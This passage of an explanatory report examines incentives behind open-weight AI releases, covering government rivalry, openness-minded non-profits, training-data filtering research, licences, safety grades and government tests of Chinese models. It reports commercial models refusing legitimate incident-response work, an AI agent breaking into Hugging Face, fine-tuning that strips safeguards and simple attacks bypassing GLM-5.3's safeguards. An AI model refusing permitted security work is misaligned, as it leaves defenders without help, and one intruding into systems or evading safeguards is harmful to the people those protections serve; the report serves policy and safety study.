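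The order could work only because Anthropic had kept the weights closed. An administration that encourages companies to publish their best models gives up this power over any model that later proves dangerous. American officials have little control over Chinese open weights for the same reason. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by October the United States was relying on procurement bans, technical measures against distillation and support for American competitors.

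Government money could encourage care if it came with conditions. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery, so a lab that failed the safety standard would get nothing. This would avoid a soft budget constraint, where a lab gets the money however it behaves. The scheme would work only if the tests were good enough, and a government anxious to overtake China might be tempted to make the safety standard easy to meet.

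### When rivalry outweighs care

Governments can judge a release by its marginal risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and be less cautious when a rival seems likely to publish anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm worldwide, 17% of it to the government's own citizens, and that publishing would bring the country $1 billion in benefits.

| Chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model anyway | Average harm prevented at home by withholding | Average harm prevented worldwide | Choice of a government that counts only its own people |
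|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.7 billion | $10 billion | Withhold |
| 50% | $850 million | $5 billion | Publish |
| 80% | $340 million | $2 billion | Publish |

The government publishes if it thinks there is more than about a 41% chance that its rival will too, although withholding would be better for the world in every row. If it also values being ahead of the rival for its own sake, it will publish at a lower probability. If each government expects the other to publish, both may release models that neither would have released if it had expected the other to withhold.

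American policy after January 2025 fits this pattern. Officials and experts in Washington had been debating the risks of open models before DeepSeek released R1. After the release, Donald Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and his adviser David Sacks used it to argue for less regulation. Meinhardt and colleagues think R1 and later Chinese models probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open weights to compete, though some of the change was already under way.

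Fear of a rival's model can have the same effect in China. In September 2026 the state security minister wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, concluded that China needed its own Mythos. A country can defend itself with such a model without publishing it, so this fear is a clearer reason to develop models quickly than to release them openly.

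Rivalry is less likely to override caution when a government can see that the harm would reach its own country. A country's own criminals can use open weights, as can its enemies, and an AI system that escaped human control might not stay abroad. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China and the United States should slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. In 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), an official of the Chinese planning agency also described AI safety as a shared problem that no single company or country could solve.

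The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss restraint. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting.

Hedlin argues that agreement on open-weight models would be easier if both countries produced strong ones, because each would then give up something comparable. Such an agreement would also be fairly easy to police, since each government could download and test the other's models. A government could not undo a release that broke the rules, but it could respond by no longer holding back its own models. It would be harder for either government to check what the other was doing with models it kept secret.

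## What restrains organisations that see openness as a duty?

Some developers publish their work because they believe they should, whether or not it pays. Five have been especially influential: EleutherAI, LAION, the BigScience project, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Nous Research. Most have had little money to lose in a lawsuit and few paying customers who might leave, so fear of financial loss can't explain much of the care they take.

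### Why they publish

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had just announced and kept closed. It is now a non-profit institute with 15 full- and part-time staff. EleutherAI considers AI both promising and potentially dangerous, and objects to leaving decisions about it to the employees of a handful of companies. It also wants independent researchers to have access to model weights, which they need to study how large models work.

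LAION, a German non-profit, is better known for data than for models. Its LAION-5B dataset contains links to nearly six billion captioned images, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained the model on part of it. In 2023 LAION campaigned for a publicly funded international supercomputer, so that open AI research would not depend on a few large companies.

BigScience was a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, coordinated by Hugging Face. They used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model about the size of GPT-3, and published it in July 2022 so that researchers outside the big companies could study such a model. They trained it on 46 human languages, including several that commercial developers had neglected.

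Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, stresses reproducible science. It publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the final weights. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and intermediate versions to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make AI progress look greater than it is. They could not have done this with the weights alone. In Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024), Ai2's chief executive at the time, Ali Farhadi, also defended openness on safety grounds, saying it was better to have millions of experts able to fix a problem than a handful.

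The American startup Nous Research says on its website that it wants powerful AI in the hands of "the many rather than the privileged few". Its earlier mission statement supported the "unrestricted availability and use" of open models. It also intends its Hermes models to refuse fewer requests. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) says that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime", whereas commercial models may refuse instructions on moral grounds.

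Some reasons for openness leave more room for caution than others. An organisation that publishes models so that scientists can study them could give a dangerous one only to approved researchers and still achieve much of its aim. An organisation that wants to disperse power would find this harder to accept, because someone would have to decide whom to approve.

### When supporters reward release

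A company can benefit from withholding a model that it could sell, whereas an organisation whose supporters value openness can benefit from publishing even a risky one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a non-profit has $5 million and that disappointed donors would give it $2 million less if it withheld its next model. Publishing the model carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would close the organisation and do $1 billion of harm to other people. The average cost to the non-profit is then $50,000 if it publishes and $2 million if it withholds. A purely self-interested non-profit would withhold the model only if the chance of disaster were above 40%.

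The non-profit would withhold the model if it counted each dollar of the $10 million in expected harm to other people as about 20 cents of its own losses. But it also values openness for its own sake, and the more good it expects from publishing, the more weight it must give to possible victims before it decides to withhold.

Funders reward openness. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes an award of $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open AI infrastructure for science. Ai2 would find it hard to justify keeping the resulting models closed. Organisations committed to openness also press one another and companies to be more open. After OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Ai2's Hannaneh Hajishirzi called for "deeper, more verifiable standards of openness", according to GeekWire, and contrasted the release with Ai2's own, which include tools for examining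 the training data.

The same pressure may affect conditions of use. Ai2 first published Dolma, the dataset behind its early Olmo models, under a licence that restricted some uses. In April 2024 it switched to a standard open-data licence without those restrictions.

Nous Research advertises its models' lack of restrictions. When it announced Hermes 4 in 2025, it called the models "unencumbered by censorship". VentureBeat reported that they would respond to nearly any request, without the guardrails standard in commercial systems. Users who chose Hermes for this reason might leave if Nous added safeguards.

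However, Nous now has more to lose. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, reports that it raised $90 million in October 2026, a sum its chief executive called "modest in modern fundraising". Its new customers may affect how careful it is more than the money does. A business that uses an agent with its own customers has reason to want predictable behaviour, though that does little to protect third parties.

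A group with few assets can still respond strongly to some kinds of harm, as LAION did. After Stanford researchers found in December 2023 that its datasets linked to images of child sexual abuse, LAION took them offline. It published a new version in August 2024, after working with child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links to suspected abuse material. Distributing such material is a crime, and the prospect of a criminal charge would deter even an organisation with little money. But LAION could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

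So far, the modest abilities of these organisations' models have limited the danger. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, a researcher who left Ai2 in 2026 wrote that the Olmo models had been influential despite "obviously being far from the frontier in performance".

### EleutherAI's filtered models

EleutherAI has looked for safeguards that would survive an open release. Most developers teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, and anyone who downloads them can usually undo the safeguard with a few hundred steps of further training. EleutherAI instead tried to stop the model from learning that knowledge.

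O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on all the data, and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

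The filter began with a list of about 6,000 terms that are common in papers on the subject. A simple text search kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total. The strict version of the filter deleted the rest. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but for the last 50 billion tokens it used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged, so it removed about 5% of the documents in that stage, compared with 9% under the strict version. Running the search and the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

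O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about background knowledge that is related to bioweapons but not dangerous in itself. Someone who always picked the longest of the four options would get 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The best filtered models scored close to chance on the subject and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

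The team then attacked its own models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models learned some of the missing knowledge but still did worse than the unfiltered one, while a model with safeguards added after training soon caught up with it. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo those added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge. Honest users might therefore also remove added safeguards by accident when they adapt a model.

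The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing when it deals with the forbidden subject, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack used little computing power. Each run took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and an attacker who could do that could probably do more. They thought good training data might be a greater obstacle, because the test questions and papers they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Even so, a well-funded group could pay for such data.

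The team published its models and code but withheld the documents it had filtered out, as a precaution. EleutherAI gave up little by withholding them, but the decision shows that a group devoted to openness can make an exception for safety. Openness also helped produce the research. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, points out that companies have the computing power for such experiments but hesitate to reveal their training methods, for fear of competitors and copyright lawsuits. EleutherAI had no such secrets to protect, so others can use and test its method.

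### What later research found about filtering

Some of that testing has weakened the case for filtering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, in one comparison of EleutherAI's models, the apparent advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse. Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering was easy to undo in the protein models they studied. However, they cite evidence from language models with up to 1.8 billion weights that filtering affects larger models more. If that trend continues, EleutherAI's results may understate the benefit for the much larger models that companies publish.

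Another problem is that filters also remove harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that, like EleutherAI's, removed over 8% of the training data. It caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of what it removed was harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could keep useful text that contains a few unwanted words.

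Other researchers have tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also repeatedly trained the model to do worse on such text while it learned everything else. In a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work for weapons.

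Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider evidence on filtering in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Filtering seems to work best when developers can remove a whole field of science. It works less well for narrow topics, or for tendencies such as using toxic language, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge. It was ineffective when tried on gpt-oss. It is also uncertain whether filtering could make a model worse at hacking without making it worse at defending computers, since both draw on the same knowledge. This gap is serious because hacking is one of the areas in which models have recently improved fastest.

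### BigScience's use restrictions

BigScience tried to restrain users of its model, BLOOM. Anyone could download it, but the licence prohibited 13 uses. Users could not, for example, use BLOOM to exploit children, spread false information to harm others, or give medical advice, and they could not publish its text without disclosing that a machine had written it. Anyone who adapted BLOOM and shared the result had to pass on the same restrictions.

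BigScience's licence restricted how BLOOM could be used. The usual definition of open-source software does not allow such restrictions, so BLOOM did not qualify, and some supporters of openness objected.

The idea nevertheless spread. Stable Diffusion came with a licence based on BigScience's, and Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences of this kind by the end of 2023. Compliance has been poor. James Jewitt and colleagues compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the applications built on them, and reported in 2025 that in about a third of the links they traced, the application had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

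A licence gives a developer grounds to sue, but it first has to find the person who broke the terms. A company with a reputation and a legal department may obey them, but a criminal who has downloaded the weights has little reason to, and a non-profit has little money to pursue offenders. Stable Diffusion's licence banned using the model to harm children, yet Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. Use restrictions are evidence that BigScience cared about misuse, but they gave victims much less protection than safeguards in the model itself might have.

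### Will someone else release it anyway?

Organisations that publish models often argue that withholding them would achieve nothing. EleutherAI made this case early, in a blog post by its co-founder Connor Leahy (reported in InfoQ, 2021). It argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 occurred when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that a simple method would work if someone spent enough on it. It added that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, almost anyone with money could.

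The post also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would probably cause more than 99% of the damage. It argued that these people could obtain a model whatever EleutherAI did, so withholding one would mainly hurt researchers, including those working on safety. But EleutherAI said it would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do.

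The history of GPT-3 supports only part of this argument, because secrecy barely delayed rich companies but considerably delayed everyone else. EleutherAI cited an OpenAI estimate that others would need about six months to catch up, and several companies quickly built similar models. But the public could not freely download a model of that size until BLOOM was released, more than two years after the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI's own largest model, published in early 2022, was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

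The delay is now much shorter, at least for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

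AISI considers the longer simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its methods to get the best from them. The results concern only hacking, and AISI warns that they do not predict how soon open models will match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026.

An organisation such as Ai2, whose models trail the best open ones, can justify publication on the grounds that anyone looking for a more dangerous model can already download one. That argument is much weaker for a developer whose model would be the most capable available. Open models lag behind closed ones only because the leading labs keep their weights closed. If those labs all published because they expected someone else to do so soon, defenders would lose the months they now have to prepare.

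### Whom withholding delays

Delaying a release by a few months may help or hurt, depending on who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states, can steal a model, copy it or develop their own. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations that protect computers and fix software, often with little money.

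Commey assumes that when a lab withholds a model, the first and last of these groups each find an adequate substitute after a random time. A group's rate of success, *λ*, stays constant however long it has waited, so its chance of still lacking a substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). If the model's usefulness to the group is *q*, publishing it at the start therefore adds *q* × *e*^(−*λt*) to the group's expected capability at year *t*.

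With Commey's illustrative rates, and opportunistic attackers who could hardly find a substitute at all, the effect after one year is:

| Group | Rate (*λ*) | Chance of having a substitute if the lab withholds | Gain in access from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

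In this example, withholding the model hinders defenders more than it hinders sophisticated attackers, which supports EleutherAI's argument. But it also stops nearly all opportunistic misuse, and the result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. If the rate is 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, and the model is equally useful to both, publishing adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

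Commey then compares four policies: hosted access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost none. The comparison includes the benefits of access, harm from misuse, and a one-off penalty for open releases, which nobody can recall. It assumes that the lab keeps to its announced policy, that the groups find substitutes independently, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. Sophisticated attackers can remove any safeguards from open weights, but some opportunistic attackers cannot or do not bother.

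Permanent hosted access does best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and hosted access was best in 2.5% of those with the mildest opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most severe. Across all combinations, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%.

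These figures depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Hosted access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. Nobody has measured how quickly real attackers and defenders find substitutes, and the gap AISI measured between release dates does not show this. A small hospital may still be unable to run a model that it can download. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 advanced chips to run Kimi K3.

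Even so, the model shows that the disagreement is about how much damage opportunistic attackers do. EleutherAI's early argument works if they do little. The spread of abuse imagery made with open image models suggests that, for some harms, they do a great deal, since most offenders could not have trained an image model themselves. The same reasoning supports Nous adding safeguards, even though experts can remove them, because they can still deter casual misuse. They are worth having if the harm they prevent outweighs the trouble they cause honest users.

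Safeguards on commercial models can hinder legitimate security work. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commey recounts that the company asked commercial models to help investigate, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events without sending them to another company. This supports the claim that open weights can help defenders, though a hosted service could also have offered investigators special access.

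Commey adds that a lab selling hosted access may withhold more than is best for society, because it keeps the revenue while defenders suffer from the delay. Donors who reward openness encourage release.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions do not prevent harmful releases when many organisations can publish similar models independently. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse. If each member of a group can take a step alone, and each does so when it believes the step is beneficial, the most optimistic member determines whether it happens. Harmful steps then happen too often, even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless. Runway's release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the same structure, since Stability AI had held the model back.

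Suppose releasing a model is worth −1 to society, but nobody knows this. Each organisation makes its own estimate, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single organisation publishes 16% of the time. With five organisations, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

Organisations that see openness as a duty may also all tend to overrate its benefits. If each of the five overestimated the value of release by 0.5 on average, the chance that at least one would publish would rise to 84%. But organisations that read the same test results will make similar errors, so five of them behave more like one or two independent organisations, which weakens the unilateralist's curse.

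A natural reply is that the curse assumes the release is harmful. If the release is truly worth +1, a single organisation will wrongly withhold the model 16% of the time, and it helps to have others that might publish it. Giving every organisation a veto would create the opposite problem. The table compares four ways to decide, using the same errors as before:

| Who decides | Chance of a harmful release (worth −1) | Chance of a beneficial release (worth +1) |
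|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| All five must agree | Under 0.1% | 42% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |

If harmful and beneficial releases were equally common, letting any one organisation publish would do exactly as badly as requiring all five to agree. A majority vote would do best, because the errors tend to cancel out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg likewise suggested that people in this position should give weight to the others' views instead of acting on their own judgement alone. Developers have no such vote, but each could ask why others with a similar model have held back. Alternatively, the five could bring the chance of a harmful release back down to 16% if each published only when its estimate was above about 0.8, rather than above zero.

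Mistaken caution also harms people. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that if the best models stay closed, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies whose systems they cannot inspect or adapt. It recommends allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It accepts that governments might require outside tests before release, which would give every developer better evidence for deciding whether to release a model.

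Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on open weights but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. It predicts that criminals will cause limited damage with open models before they can cause a catastrophe, and that governments will then act quickly. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the first AI-assisted attacks would probably kill few people. The essay acknowledges that attempts are rare and AI progress is fast, so a deadly attack might come without a smaller one to warn of it.

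The table gives equal weight to wrongly releasing a model and wrongly withholding one, but only a decision to withhold can be reversed, although the benefits of an earlier release would be lost. This is a reason to require stronger evidence before releasing a model that would add a new danger.

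## Do developers' safety practices match their incentives?

If self-interest largely determines how careful developers are, the five kinds of developer should behave differently. The table gives the behaviour that each kind's gains and losses predict, and a finding that would count against the prediction:

| Kind of developer | What its incentives predict | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
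| Well-capitalised frontier company | Extensive testing and a published safety policy, but only short delays while rivals are close | A rich company that tests little |
| Young company with little to lose | Little testing and quick release | A startup that delays a release for safety |
| Academic group | Few risk tests, and most care over problems that colleagues or courts would notice | Routine risk assessments that no rule requires |
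| State-linked lab | Care over political content and harm at home, less over harm abroad | Strong safeguards for a model used mainly by foreigners |
| Organisation committed to openness | Publication by default, with any safeguards built into the model | A decision to withhold a finished model |

Rich companies that profit from free models, such as Alibaba, should test about as thoroughly as frontier labs, though they have more reason to publish weights.

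### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison that uses one method is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it hopes public grades will put reputational pressure on companies. It gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

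| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The overall grade also covers matters such as military work and whistleblower protections, so the last two columns are a better guide to release caution.

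The top and bottom of the table fit the predictions. The three companies that sell access to the strongest models did best, and two younger companies that publish their weights did worst. Beyond that, wealth predicts the scores poorly. Google's parent company has far more money than Anthropic, but Google DeepMind came third, behind Anthropic. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai, but they scored almost the same and both failed on risk assessment.

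xAI fits worst of all. Trout thought it more likely than the other AI startups to be able to pay a $20 billion judgment, yet the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. They also found that xAI had no procedure connecting the danger thresholds in its safety framework to decisions about release. A model could therefore cross a threshold without any effect on its launch. This supports Trout's view that a shortage of money is not the main reason large AI companies take too little care.

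The rankings have also changed too quickly for the companies' finances to explain. In the seven months between the December 2025 edition and this one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework. This suggests that a company's managers can do much more or much less about safety while its incentives stay roughly the same.

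Even leading developers weakened their safety commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all diluted or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers, and some made pausing depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The retreat fits the prediction that rich labs will accept only short delays while rivals are close. But a weaker promise does not always mean less care. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models later in 2026, after it had weakened its promise to do so.

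The index covers no universities, non-profits or government labs, and it leaves out Moonshot, Amazon and Microsoft. It can therefore test the predictions for only two of the five kinds of developer, and only for their best-known members.

### Who reports safety tests?

By June 2026, the five American companies in the index had published safety frameworks and the other four had not, though DeepSeek published a summary of its policy that December. This split matches nationality exactly and wealth fairly well, except that Alibaba is wealthy and had not published a framework. The institute notes that the five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so some of what looks like voluntary care may be a response to the law.

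Counting safety frameworks also makes the differences between developers look larger than they are. xAI got a D for its framework, only slightly better than the D- that Alibaba and Z.ai got without one. The experts thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected China's regulations, which apply whether or not a company writes its own policy.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, compared several developers of open and closed models and found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish. The report circulated again in February 2026, but it dates from July 2025 and describes the market at that time. Meta had published the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the model against its own safety framework, which did not commit Meta to disclose such assessments. Mistral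 had published a framework for moderating what users type, but no further tests of what its models could do.

Meta's omission does not fit the predictions well, because the company could easily have paid for an assessment and had much to lose. Meta may have done one without publishing the results. Either way, outsiders could not check whether the framework had affected the release.

Özcan and colleagues also contrast Anthropic with DeepSeek. Anthropic had warned that its Claude Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it kept the weights closed. DeepSeek's updated R1 did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because general benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, and because Anthropic would have kept the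 weights closed for commercial reasons anyway.

A more systematic count comes from Casper and colleagues, who read the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models. They took the ten organisations whose models people had downloaded most from Hugging Face, among those that released a language model between January and October 2025, and examined each one's most popular model from that year. They looked for five kinds of safeguard:

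| Safeguard | Developers that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Removing or selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing a version altered for harmful use | 1 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist such alteration | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tools for tracing copies of the model | 0 of 10 |

The first row fits the wealth prediction. Seven of the ten developers are large or richly funded companies. Six of them (Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft) mentioned choosing data for safety, but LG did not. Neither did DeepSeek, Z.ai or the only academic developer on the list, a university group in Beijing.

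The second row fits much less well. Only OpenAI reported testing an altered version of its model, although Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could all have afforded to. Some of their models were small, so the companies may have seen little danger to test for. Casper and colleagues also stress that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it, and that they did not judge quality, so a sentence or two about data was enough to count.

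Documents for image and video models gave even less detail. Casper and colleagues examined six such models, and the documents for two of them mentioned choosing data for safety. One of the two models came from Alibaba. The other came from Black Forest Labs, a young German company and so a small exception to the rule that young companies report less.

### Three developers in August 2025

OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests, then published their weights on 5 August along with the results of its attempts to make them dangerous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. DeepSeek's V3.1, for example, came out about two weeks after gpt-oss.

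These models were similar in ability and all had open weights, and their developers had the same science available, so none of these factors can easily explain why only OpenAI published such tests. If wealth were the main cause, Alibaba should have published them too, since it was large and profitable while OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year.

Differences in what the companies stood to lose by waiting may explain more. OpenAI earned its money from closed models, so postponing a free one had little effect on its revenue. DeepSeek's reputation depended on its open models, and a delay would have given rivals time to take the attention. OpenAI also had more reason to fear a scandal, because it had already promised to test the model against its safety framework and bad publicity could have hurt ChatGPT sales.

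These explanations all rely on self-interest, but other explanations also fit the evidence. OpenAI already had a team that did such tests and a habit of publishing the results. American companies also face a press and a research community that ask for safety reports in English. Three companies are too few to show which difference mattered most. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have tested their models privately and judged them safe.

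OpenAI's tests did not stop other people from altering gpt-oss, and hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed appeared after its release. The tests were still useful because OpenAI had allowed for such changes when it ran them.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have tested several Chinese open-weight models, so there is evidence of how the safeguards perform as well as what the developers wrote about them. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. At hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which is consistent with the four-month gap that UK AISI measured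 on short tasks.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. They allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did. But CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might resist attempts to trick or hijack it better than other Chinese models the centre had tested. Z.ai may therefore have put more work into safeguards than its Chinese rivals.

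The British and American institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved attacking browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

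Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, which fits the prediction that a young company will spend little on preventing harm to strangers. Moonshot had opened hosted access on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments published their first results on 23 July, so Moonshot had a few days to reconsider, but it still published the weights. It could use the results to argue for doing so, because stronger models already existed, though their weights were closed.

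The tests used few tasks, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities. Only the finding on safeguards is evidence of how much care each company took.

### Z.ai's delay and Anthropic's warning

Z.ai's release plan for its next model, GLM-5.3, does not fit the predictions well. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia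 AI told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Z.ai delayed the model's release by two weeks, although it had no published safety framework and a company with little to lose would be expected to rush. It had more to lose than a typical startup because it had gone public in Hong Kong that January. The delay was short, and publicly describing a model as dangerously good at hacking also advertises it. But the delay still counts as release caution, because two weeks matter when rivals release models every month.

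Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though defenders could benefit too.

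Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion because GLM-5.3 competes with Claude. Anthropic published the report in late September, shortly before it filed to go public. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that both sides have financial interests, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models.

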